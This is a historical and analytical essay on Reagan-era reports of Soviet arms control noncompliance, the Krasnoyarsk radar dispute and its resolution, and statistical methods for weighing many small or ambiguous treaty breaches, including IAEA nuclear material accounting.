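The March 1987 report was three months late. In a memorandum to the president, *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, national security adviser Frank Carlucci blamed competing priorities and the "contentiousness" of most compliance issues. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) gave findings on five separate issues under the ABM Treaty.

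| Issue | What the treaty prohibits | Grade in March 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radars inland or facing inwards | Violation |
| Mobility of missile-defence components | Developing, testing or deploying mobile land-based systems | Evidence ambiguous, but a "potential violation" |
| Concurrent testing with air defences | Testing air-defence components "in an ABM mode" | Evidence insufficient for a full assessment, but "probably" a violation |
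| Abilities of modern air-defence missiles | Giving air defences the capability to counter strategic missiles | Evidence insufficient |
| Rapid reloading of launchers | Systems for reloading launchers rapidly | Ambiguous |

Each rule blocked a different route to a national missile defence. Mobile equipment would let a country deploy a defence in months instead of years. The Soviet Union had air-defence missiles and radars all over its territory, so if they could also stop strategic missiles, it would already have much of a national defence. The treaty did not limit the number of interceptors in storage, so a launcher that crews could reload quickly might replace several ordinary ones.

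Only the radar finding was unqualified. Reagan did not attach probabilities to the others, and it is unclear how they rank, since the mobility finding was both "ambiguous" and a "potential violation". His sixth finding, on whether the Soviets were preparing to defend their whole country, was that "the aggregate of the Soviet Union's ABM and ABM-related actions" in all five areas "suggests that the USSR may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

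An aggregate finding like this can be legitimate, because the question was what the Soviets were planning, and even lawful conduct can be evidence of a plan. But Reagan sometimes counted too much as evidence. Although he accepted that three new radars on the Soviet periphery complied with the treaty, he took their overlapping coverage as a sign that their main purpose was to detect and track missiles, which is what lawful early-warning radars do.

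The larger problem is that each of the five separate findings ends by stating that this conduct "and other ABM-related" activities suggest preparations for a national defence. The same conclusion appears six times, based on the same body of evidence, so anyone who read the six statements as separate warnings would have counted the radar six times. The oddest finding is the one on air-defence missiles, where the administration admits that it has too little evidence to assess compliance, then in the next sentence uses the same conduct as a sign of a national defence. To its credit, the administration did not let the general suspicion raise the individual grades, and reloading remained "ambiguous".

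### What five findings are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the Soviets are preparing a national defence, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each of the five findings is twice as likely if they are preparing one as if they are not. If the findings are independent, each one doubles the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 32, to 32 to 9, which is a probability of 32/41, or 78 per cent.

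Now suppose the five findings share one innocent cause, so that if the Soviets are not preparing a defence, either all five appear or none do. After the first finding, the analyst learns nothing from the other four. The odds double only once, to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18 per cent. The table gives the cases in between and adds an analyst who starts at 50 per cent.

| Findings that count as independent | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
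|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 67% |
| 2 | 31% | 80% |
| 3 | 47% | 89% |
| 4 | 64% | 94% |
| 5 | 78% | 97% |

A military that was modernising its air defences and testing the limits of every rule could have produced several of these findings without any plan for a national shield. New weapons no longer fitted definitions that were up to twelve years old, as Time observed, and the Soviets had been operating closer to the edge of what the agreements allowed. The findings on concurrent testing and air-defence missiles concern the same kind of equipment. Those on mobility and reloading may both have come from work on newer versions of the one missile defence that the treaty allowed the Soviets to keep and modernise. The radar is separate from both pairs. Grouped roughly this way, the five findings count as about three, which takes the first analyst to 47 per cent.

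Even that may be too high, because evidence that is insufficient to assess compliance probably should not double anyone's odds. If the radar doubles them and each of the other four findings raises them by only a fifth, the result is 32 per cent, even if the findings are completely independent. The arms control agency's 10 per cent estimate for a deployed defence differs from the starting point in the example, because the agency already had the evidence when it made the estimate, and deploying a defence is a bigger step than preparing one. But the estimate suggests that some officials gave the combined evidence little weight. The wording "suggests" and "may be preparing" is compatible with both 18 per cent and 78 per cent.

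The shared cause can also be the observers' own method. The finding on nuclear tests depended on estimating the yields of distant explosions from their signals, and in 1987 the government was reviewing its methods for doing so. If the method overstated Soviet yields, it would have made many lawful tests look too large, and a long list of suspicious tests would have been little better evidence of a violation than a short one. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the secret text behind the March report, ordered further studies, including studies of non-seismic methods. An independent method was the right remedy because it would not share the old one's errors.

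Suspicion can have the same effect. Everard describes how in 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, picked some of the agency's most vocal critics to assess its intelligence on the Soviet Union. This "Team B" concluded that Moscow was seeking strategic superiority, which contradicted the CIA's own analysts. Several of its members helped to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against SALT II, and the Reagan administration recruited heavily from the committee's board. People who started at 50 per cent would have found the aggregate convincing however they counted the findings, while people who started at 10 per cent would have been convinced only if they believed that nearly all the findings were independent.

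### Radioactive dust and sincerity

The administration also used small breaches to question Soviet good faith. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows underground nuclear tests only if they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Debris from Soviet tests had crossed the border many times, which the 1987 report treated as a clear violation. Reagan acknowledged in the same report that the debris posed no calculable risk to health or the environment and that the infractions had "no apparent military significance". He objected instead to the Soviets' repeated refusal to discuss them, which, he wrote, "calls into question their sincerity on the whole range of arms control agreements".

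This argument does not depend on the leaks adding up to anything. A government that will not discuss even a trivial breach may be showing that it does not take complaints seriously, and the refusal is stronger evidence of this when the breach is trivial, because admitting it would have done little harm. But the Soviets may instead have been protecting the secrecy of their test sites, or they may have thought the matter was not worth an admission of guilt. By Reagan's own account, experts from the two countries had met four times in the past year to discuss nuclear testing, so the Soviets were not refusing to discuss the subject in general.

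The step from one treaty to "the whole range" of agreements is harder to justify. A fair assessment of sincerity would weigh the Soviet admission of late dismantling in 1976 against the silence over fallout, but the report covered only the conduct that caused concern. The administration also found fault when the Soviets kept the rules. It accepted that since 1981 they had announced every military exercise the Helsinki accords required them to, but criticised them for not announcing smaller ones voluntarily, and concluded that they followed the accords "in letter, but rarely in spirit". That may be true, but a government criticised for strict compliance as well as for breaches can do little to improve its record.

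### Critics and the administration's reply

Shortly before the first report came out, Michael Krepon, then at the Carnegie Endowment, told Time that the Soviets usually exploited ambiguities in treaties and that critics of arms control promptly called this a violation. Exploiting an ambiguity may be underhanded, and it may justify a demand for clearer wording, but it does not show that a government is willing to break a rule it accepts as binding.

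The commission in Geneva could sometimes supply that wording. In June 1985 the two governments signed an understanding on operating air-defence and missile-defence components at the same time. According to the December directive, the understanding might prevent future concerns if observed. The 1987 finding on concurrent testing did not mention it, and repeated the charge that the Soviets had probably committed a violation and had not fully satisfied American concerns. The understanding did not make past conduct lawful, but it was evidence about how the Soviets responded to complaints.

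The December 1985 report drew the sharpest criticism. Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control Association called it an "unbalanced assessment" that ignored the many agreements the Soviets were clearly keeping. Krepon objected to the charge that the Soviets had exceeded their 1979 total of 2,504 missile launchers and bombers, because the report's public version did not mention that they were dismantling old ones to make room for new ones. One American official called the report a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture.

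Administration officials replied that the secret version of the report covered the dismantling of the bombers, and that the Soviets would still be slightly over the limit because the United States did not accept their claim to have converted some bombers into refuelling tankers. The reply justifies the finding but not the public report, whose readers could not know that the excess was small and depended on a dispute over tankers.

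The charge that the reports were political is partly true by the administration's own account. In directives of both 1985 and 1987, it told officials to use their briefings of Congress, allies and the public to build knowledge of Soviet non-compliance, keep up pressure on Moscow, develop support for American responses and argue for stricter verification. A list compiled for those purposes can still be accurate, but it is unlikely to include much opposing evidence. However, the December 1985 report also dropped some earlier allegations and modified others.

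Dewey gave a better defence of drawing conclusions from ambiguous evidence. He argued that most evidence of possible violations was sketchy, and that analysts hesitated to call anything a violation without certainty, which satellites were unlikely to provide. Waiting for proof therefore favoured whichever side hid more. He listed matters that remained unclear, such as whether the SS-18 missile carried ten warheads or fourteen, and concluded that such "cumulative uncertainties" compounded the military risk. He is right that a planner has to allow for several uncertainties at once, but doing so does not make any of them more likely to be a breach. A planner might sensibly prepare for fourteen warheads without believing that there were more than ten.

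### The end of the SALT limits

The pattern contributed to Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT limits. The Interim Agreement had expired and the Senate had never approved SALT II, but since 1982 Reagan had followed a policy of not undercutting either as long as the Soviets showed the same restraint. In June 1985 he gave them more time and said he would judge them on whether they corrected their violations, reversed their military build-up and negotiated seriously on reductions. On 27 May 1986 he decided they had not done enough and announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. In July the two sides discussed the decision at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, where the Americans promised not to deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union and again proposed mutual restraint. The Soviets rejected the proposal.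 The United States stopped observing SALT II on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

Reagan wrote in the 1987 report that the "primary reason" for abandoning the SALT limits was the continuing pattern of Soviet non-compliance. He had also long considered SALT II seriously flawed, and it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it. The clearest Soviet breach was the Krasnoyarsk radar, the one unqualified violation of the ABM Treaty, but the United States remained a party to that treaty, which was legally binding. The SALT limits were political commitments, and several of the main charges under them concerned the SS-25 missile. Pressed by senators who wanted proportionate responses, Reagan used the Soviet record on all the agreements to justify leaving the ones that were easiest to leave.

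The administration also considered Soviet non-compliance when planning new strategic and chemical weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative, its research programme for a shield against missiles. It thus used its suspicion that the Soviets were building a nationwide missile defence to argue for research into an American one.

After 1986 the body of the reports no longer covered SALT violations, because the United States had stopped observing the agreements. The tone softened toward the end of the decade. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the 1988 report described how the Soviets had corrected some problems under the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles after American diplomats raised them, though without admitting a breach. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* still treats the 1985 findings as proof that Moscow was "dangerously unscrupulous" about its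 obligations. The Soviet government itself soon provided evidence to support at least the finding on the radar.

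## What the Soviet admission and records showed, 1988 to 1992

By the summer of 1988 the Soviet Union had slowed work on the Krasnoyarsk radar and let three American congressmen walk through it, but the buildings were still standing. In June the twenty senators who suspected the radar was for battle management urged Reagan to declare it a material breach, which would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. The two governments had to review the treaty every five years, and the next review was due by October.

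### The threat to declare a material breach

Reagan's advisers disagreed about the declaration at a White House meeting in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. They argued that the United States had no current project that the treaty forbade, whereas the Soviets could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency answered that the Soviets could soon install radar equipment in the buildings at Krasnoyarsk, and should not benefit from an illegal act. The chiefs assumed that the treaty was still restraining the Soviets. The administration found that Moscow might be preparing a national defence, and both could be true only if Moscow was preparing in case the treaty ended.

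Reagan compromised by making the radar the main item at the review and telling the Pentagon to study possible responses, including the declaration, in case the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar.

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. General William Burns, director of the arms control agency, led the American side, and Viktor Karpov, head of arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, led the Soviet side. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces White House staff messages about their private lunches. At the first, Karpov said the Soviets recognised that the radar was in the wrong location. He offered to fit baffles that would narrow its beam to space tracking, and to let American inspectors check them. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar to avoid worsening relations. In return, he wanted a joint statement of satisfaction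 with the treaty, and asked that the Americans not "rub its nose in it". By 30 August he had retreated, saying that he had no instructions to allow destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested informally that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. The Americans refused, because a standing radar would not restore the years of notice that the treaty was supposed to give.

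The review ended without agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American delegation said it would have to consider declaring a material breach, and ruled out any new agreement on strategic arms until the radar came down. It also repeated the finding that the "totality" of its concerns suggested a Soviet defence of the whole country. The Soviet delegation replied the next day. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988), it "once again confirmed" that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and denied that the American concerns, singly or together, gave grounds for suspecting a national defence.

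Karpov, the delegation's leader, had privately conceded eight days earlier that the radar was in the wrong location, but the delegation still repeated the claim he had abandoned. Its denial about a national defence, in the same statement, was much closer to the truth.

Another Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, was blunter. He told the American diplomat Edward Ifft on 31 August that the radar was a stupid mistake, and a week later that those responsible were dead and that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev. Ifft (1988) reported this to Washington in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. He also criticised the 1972 negotiators for never agreeing how to tell a missile-defence radar from a space-tracking one, which he thought had given the Soviets their cover story. He noticed, too, that some members of his own delegation were "full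 of undisguised glee" that the problem remained unsolved.

### How much to tear down

Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, came to Washington three weeks later with Gorbachev's offer of an international space centre. He asked George Shultz, the secretary of state, why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz replied that the limit on inland radars was the treaty's chief protection against a sudden break-out, so Krasnoyarsk was "not just a technical violation without real meaning". He did not object to a space centre as long as no part of a large phased array remained in it.

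The two sides then argued about what "dismantle" meant. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, Nitze and Timbie proposed two tests to Shultz: the site must lose any ability to give early warning, and whatever remained must not shorten the time needed to build a forbidden radar. To pass, the Soviets would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply and perhaps the offices. Karpov offered to remove only the face of the transmitting antenna, since the receiver was useless without it. Burns asked him what would stop the Soviets from putting a transmitter back. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), Karpov explained the Soviets' reluctance by the money they had already spent on the site, "perhaps as much as a billion rubles", and said the decision to build it dated from Brezhnev's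 time.

Shultz and Shevardnadze also discussed a much smaller matter. The Soviets had moved parts of two missile-defence radars from a test range to Gomel, in the west of the country, and said they were using them there to test ordinary dish antennas. The treaty prohibited the move whatever its purpose. Shultz explained that the negotiators had not wanted small radars to spread, because a large number of them could "add up to a significant capability". The rule existed to prevent this accumulation, so nobody had to estimate a total before calling one relocated radar a violation. Shultz still did not think Gomel was "a big enough deal to warrant all this trouble".

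Shevardnadze asked why the Soviets would have invited American experts to Gomel if they had meant to break the treaty. Colin Powell, then national security adviser, said that the United States had raised the problem privately before reporting it to Congress as a minor one, and that renewed assembly work at Gomel was making it a larger one. He did not claim that the site was dangerous. The Soviets were willing to destroy the parts, but only in a settlement that also covered Krasnoyarsk.

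### Shevardnadze's admission

The settlement came a year later, under a new American president. According to Arms Control Wonk, Shevardnadze told James Baker, Shultz's successor, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning, that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty".

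The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* reported the rest of his explanation. He said the Soviet leaders had taken some time to learn "the whole truth" about the station, and implied that the military had misled them. He complained about the millions of rubles spent building it and the further cost of taking it down. He also said the admission gave his government the right to insist on a clear answer about the American radars in Greenland and England.

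The claim that the military deceived the leadership about the radar is doubtful. In a note of 24 December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced the interior of the country to cover the north-eastern direction of missile attack. Katayev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, mentioned the space-tracking explanation only as something the Soviets had told the Americans, who disputed it. Shevardnadze himself signed the paper of November 1987 that offered to dismantle the equipment as a last resort. Perhaps the military did deceive the leaders when the radar was new, but Katayev, who was close to them, wrote his note almost two years before the Soviet delegation repeated the space-tracking explanation in Geneva.

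The admission removed an obstacle to the START I treaty on strategic arms, which the American and Soviet presidents signed in July 1991. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, sent that February, Bush (1991) credited the American demand for strict compliance with some positive results and enclosed a special report on the radar. When the American government reviewed Soviet violations in March 1993, the plan was for the site to become a furniture factory.

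### Why the Soviets built it there

Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who had worked on the Soviet side of arms control, described how the site was chosen in a 1995 book that Arms Control Wonk quotes. The Soviets would have needed a site such as Norilsk, in the far north, to close the gap in the north-east lawfully, but the weather there would have made building extremely hard and there was no infrastructure to support it. Building near Krasnoyarsk was far easier. After much debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff "tipped" the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". The two men wrote that nobody imagined the political trouble that would follow.

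Savel'yev and Detinov wrote this account years afterwards. It agrees with what Karpov, Roslyakov and Shevardnadze said, but all of these men had reason to prefer a story in which dead leaders had made a mistake to save money, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among people with different interests. Katayev's note is better evidence because he was not writing for foreigners. It confirms that the radar was for early warning but doesn't mention cost. Still, cost explains why the builders accepted the lost minutes of warning, and the radar's design was poorly suited to managing a missile defence. Russia also put a new warning radar into service at Yeniseysk, in the same region, in 2017, when the ABM Treaty no longer existed. The most likely explanation by far is that the Soviets built a warning radar inland to save money.

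On this evidence, the Soviet government acted in bad faith over Article VI(b). Officials debated the site at length, so it is hard to believe that they overlooked a rule that named both location and direction, and the government then gave a false explanation for six years. The Reagan administration was right to reject that explanation, but it was wrong at least about the motive it found most alarming, since the Soviets had broken the rule to avoid building in the Arctic. The case supports the officials who had argued for "effective" verification because they believed the Soviets would break a provision even where they gained nothing militarily. It also weakens the argument that the political risk of exposure would deter small breaches, because the men who chose the site apparently did not expect much of a reaction.

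### How the other accusations turned out

The radar was the clearest of the administration's charges. Later evidence treats the others very unevenly.

| Accusation | How firmly the administration made it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar breached the ABM Treaty | "Almost certainly" in 1984, then without qualification | Held up; the Soviets admitted it |
| Preparing a national missile defence | "May be preparing" | Failed as a claim about a decision to deploy; true of some research |
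| Offensive biological weapons programme | No doubt expressed | Held up; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| "Yellow rain" toxin attacks in South-East Asia | No doubt expressed | Disputed; most of the physical evidence has collapsed |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely" | Failed; the United States dropped it in 1990 |

The suspicion about a national missile defence had some basis. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses Katayev's papers to reconstruct a Soviet leadership decision of 15 July 1985. It approved research to create the technical base by 1995 "in case the deployment of a multi-layered missile defense system would be necessary", but did not commit the country to deploying one. The programme included the S-550, a mobile short-range system due for flight tests in 1990 and deployment in 1992. Soviet planners acknowledged that deploying it would be inconsistent with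 the treaty. The administration's worry about mobile components was therefore reasonable, even though much of this work was still on paper when the reports came out.

But these plans fell far short of a nationwide missile defence. The improved Moscow system that the Soviets were then finishing was supposed to stop one or two modern intercontinental missiles. In the November 1987 paper, written for their own leadership, six senior officials called the charge that the country was building a territorial defence biased and untrue. One of the radars at Gomel had belonged to the S-225, a project the Soviets closed in the early 1980s, which makes the story about reusing surplus equipment easier to believe. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the strongest item in the aggregate finding, had nothing to do with missile defence. Without it, the finding rested on four ambiguous or poorly supported issues.

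The most serious charge that proved true was about biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them and then greatly expanded a secret programme to make them. Scientists who left the programme from 1989 onwards described an organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia ordered an end to the offensive work and acknowledged that the military had caused a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials had blamed on bad meat. The programme was bad faith on any definition, and it went on for almost two decades. It also counts against Krass's confidence that a violation large enough to matter would be too big to hide, although he was writing about nuclear missiles and the convention had no system of inspection.

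John Behuncik's inference from small known breaches to larger hidden ones was correct in this case. However, American suspicion of the biological weapons programme came mainly from the Sverdlovsk outbreak and intelligence on particular sites, and little of it came from late dismantling or nets over silos. The inference also worked badly elsewhere. An analyst who concluded from the Krasnoyarsk deception that the Soviets were cheating on other agreements would have been right about biological weapons but wrong about the limit on nuclear tests.

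The "yellow rain" charge began with refugees from Laos and Cambodia, who described aircraft releasing yellow drops that made people ill. In 1981 the American government announced that the drops contained fungal toxins supplied by the Soviets. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues showed that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and closely matched the droppings of wild honeybees. The government never withdrew the charge, and some analysts still think the refugees had been attacked with some chemical agent. The administration had expressed as much confidence in this charge as in the one about the biological programme, so its confidence was a poor guide to which charges would hold up.

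The charge about nuclear tests failed because of a measurement error. Analysts estimated an explosion's yield from the magnitude of its seismic waves, using the formula m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to known explosions. Most of those explosions were in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy than the rock under the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test therefore produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same size, and analysts had to subtract a correction from its magnitude. If, for example, b is 0.75 and the correction is too small by 0.2 magnitude units, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a lawful test of 100 kilotons looks like one of 185.

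Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, reports that the government's committee split three to three on whether there had been a probable violation. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs and the office of the defence secretary believed there had been, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by making the charge. In 1988 Americans measured a test at Semipalatinsk directly, using a nearby cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. This method did not depend on the rock between the two countries, and together with a proper allowance for the geology it led President Bush to drop the charge in 1990. The earlier error over the geology had inflated the estimated size of every large Soviet test at the site. Hafemeister believes Reagan's decision was political and eased the pressure on Washington to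 accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He had been on the losing side, so his view of the motive deserves some caution, but the reversal supports him on the science.

### What a correction is worth as evidence

While the radar dispute was at its worst, the administration also found Soviet violations of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which required both countries to destroy a whole class of missiles under inspection. In a statement of 2 December 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said that the Soviets had resolved these problems to American satisfaction or were in the process of doing so, "unlike other instances of Soviet noncompliance". In a letter to Congress the same day, Reagan (1988) singled out the radar as a "particular Soviet failing" that would keep raising the question of material breach.

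The INF problems were mostly small, and Hafemeister describes how the Soviets dealt with them. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty prohibited, and changed the practice after discussions in the treaty's commission. They corrected errors in their declared data and agreed to give notice before moving training launchers. For ten days in March 1990 they refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the Americans modified their procedures. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed 1,846 missiles. Hafemeister attributes the infractions to sloppiness and disagreement about procedure.

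A government's response to a complaint can be better evidence of intent than the breach itself. Careless and dishonest governments may commit the same small violation, but a careless one has less reason to resist fixing it. How much a correction proves depends on what the government gives up. A government that was cheating elsewhere would gladly agree to send a notice before moving a training launcher, since it would give up almost nothing. Tearing down the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had cost perhaps a billion rubles, was a much stronger signal, though by then the government wanted a treaty on strategic arms. The men who had ordered the radar were also dead, so its demolition is good evidence of Gorbachev's intentions but very little evidence of Ustinov's.

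Refusal is also harder to interpret than Washington assumed. The administration reasonably took six years of resistance over Krasnoyarsk as a sign that the radar mattered to the Soviets. But the reasons the Soviets gave in private were sunk cost, opposition in Moscow and fear of humiliation, all of which could have existed without a plan for missile defence.

In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23 missiles, which the Soviets were supposed to have eliminated under the INF Treaty. The Soviets had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect and had not declared them. In 1991 the American government concluded that the Soviet Union had "negotiated in bad faith". Hafemeister thinks the matter is less clear, because the Americans had never asked about such transfers, partly to avoid discussing the Pershing missiles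 that West Germany owned. That explains why the negotiators did not discuss the transfers, but the Soviets were still not candid about them. The Soviets did fix problems that inspectors complained about, but that record gave no warning of the missiles they had transferred without being asked about them.

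## Rules for adding up small breaches, 1974 to 2019

When the Reagan administration concluded that Soviet breaches formed a pattern, it had no settled rule for how many breaches make a pattern, over what period, or how much measurement error to allow for. Diplomats had already attached such a rule to a treaty that the administration accused the Soviets of breaking. Nuclear inspectors, economists and international lawyers devised others for their own purposes, and the rules differ in what they add up and in what one may conclude from the total.

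### Agreeing in advance on what to overlook

The tolerance for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year applied to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States accepted the idea in its negotiating instructions in June 1974, and in October Ambassador Walter Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviets. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text of that understanding. Both sides promised to make every effort to comply. The tolerated breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

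Fred Iklé, who directed the arms control agency, complained in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a 1976 memorandum, that he had learned of the understanding only two months earlier. He called it "too loose", warned that it could make compliance very hard to monitor, and wanted the Soviets to commit themselves formally to tighter criteria. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, kept the 1974 terms. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, he instructed Stoessel to confirm them with the Soviets without committing the United States to any figure for how large a permissible breach could be, so the understanding never set a numerical limit on a "slight" breach.

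Scowcroft also decided that the United States would go on designing tests for yields up to the full 150 kilotons. Two breaches a year left little room for this. If predictions are as likely to be too low as too high, half of all tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit. A government that conducts six such tests a year has about two chances in three of exceeding the limit at least three times, even if it does not intend to cheat. To stay reliably within the tolerance, it must design most of its tests for less than the limit. Scowcroft's memorandum did call for measures to make excess yields less likely.

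The count starts again every year, so a government could overshoot slightly twice a year for a decade without a violation. To address this, Scowcroft separately instructed officials to tell the Senate that the United States would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a "general attempt" to exceed the treaty's limits. The tolerance thus set how many breaches to excuse, but each government had to judge for itself whether the excused breaches showed an intention to exceed the limits.

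An unwritten tolerance is easier to withdraw than a written one. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), the United States and the Soviet Union once had a quiet understanding that they would not publicly criticize each other when debris from their underground tests crossed borders. The Reagan administration nevertheless listed the Soviet debris as a violation. Accusing the Soviets over their nuclear yields was harder, because the administration had to argue that they had exceeded an agreed allowance.

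### Nuclear material that goes missing slowly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody removes material for weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a "significant quantity" of material in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between two stocktakings. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one explosive device. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

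These definitions supply the unit, total and threshold that John Behuncik's list of Soviet infractions lacked. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that should be in the plant according to its records, and the closing stock is the amount the operator measures there. In a plant that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles liquids or powders, the records and the measured stock will almost never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors can add the MUF from several periods into a cumulative MUF, which may show a loss that is too small to notice in any one period.

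The size of the error limits what this method can detect. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent when an operator closes the balance. In a plant that processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, that is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If inspectors raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds three standard deviations, or 24 kilograms, they have about a 2 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth. Larger plants have a larger error in kilograms, so the same loss is even harder to detect.

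A state that knows this can hide its removals inside the expected error. The agency's list of concealment methods includes this "diversion into MUF", as well as falsifying records of receipts and discards, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Accounting alone is therefore not enough, so inspectors also use seals, cameras, and unannounced or interim checks of the stock.

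The agency keeps its calculations separate from judgements about intent. When its analysts work out how a state could acquire material for a weapon, they consider which routes are technically plausible but, according to the glossary, do not judge whether the state intends to take any of them. An unexplained loss of 8 kilograms is serious whether it was caused by theft, government diversion or material stuck in a pipe, and inspectors can demand an explanation without first accusing anyone.

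### What a running total can catch

A simplified example shows the benefit of adding up small losses. A store loses 0.5 units a month, and an inspector measures each month's loss with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from month to month. The leak is half the size of a typical error, so a single reading is weak evidence of a loss.

One rule is to raise an alarm whenever a month's reading exceeds 3. With the leak, a reading exceeds 3 only if the error is above 2.5, which has a probability of 0.62 per cent. The chance of at least one alarm in 36 months is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)³⁶, or about 20 per cent. The inspector will probably get no alarm in those three years, while the store loses 18 units.

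The other rule is to add up all 36 readings and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 18. The leak contributes 36 × 0.5 = 18, so the expected total is exactly at the alarm level and the inspector catches the leak half the time. The random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of the number of months, to √36 = 6. If nothing is leaking, a total above 18 requires an error of more than three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.13 per cent. The monthly rule produces a false alarm in 4.7 per cent of clean three-year periods, because any of the 36 readings can trigger it. If the inspector accepts about as many false alarms from the total, the alarm level can be lowered to 10, and the chance of catching the leak rises to 91 per cent.

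| What happens over 36 months | Chance of an alarm: any month above 3 | Chance of an alarm: total above 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 4.7% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 leaks every month | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 leaks in the last 12 months only | 10% | 2.3% |
| 6 units go in a single month | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Nothing leaks, but the instrument reads 0.5 too high | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 leaks every month, but the instrument reads 0.5 too low | 4.7% | 0.13% |

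The total is a poor test when the loss is concentrated in time. If a leak starts in the third year, the two years without losses dilute it. A single loss of 6 units is lost in three years of noise, although the monthly rule would almost certainly catch it. The IAEA therefore uses interim checks to look for abrupt diversions and the balance over a longer period to look for protracted ones, and a government that expects both kinds of cheating needs both tests.

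The last two rows of the table show the effect of bias, which is a more serious problem than random error because it pushes every reading in the same direction. An instrument that always reads 0.5 too high produces the same record as a leak of 0.5, and further readings from it cannot distinguish the two. An instrument that always reads 0.5 too low hides such a leak completely. Even a small bias matters more as readings accumulate, because its contribution to the total grows in proportion to the number of months, while the random error grows only with the square root. With a bias of 0.1 and the alarm always set at three standard deviations of the total, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.13 per cent to 0.8 per cent after three years and 2.8 per cent after ten.

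Direct measurement at Semipalatinsk helped expose a bias of this kind in American estimates of Soviet test yields. The IAEA guards against bias by calibrating instruments with certified reference materials, whose values are known independently of the instruments.

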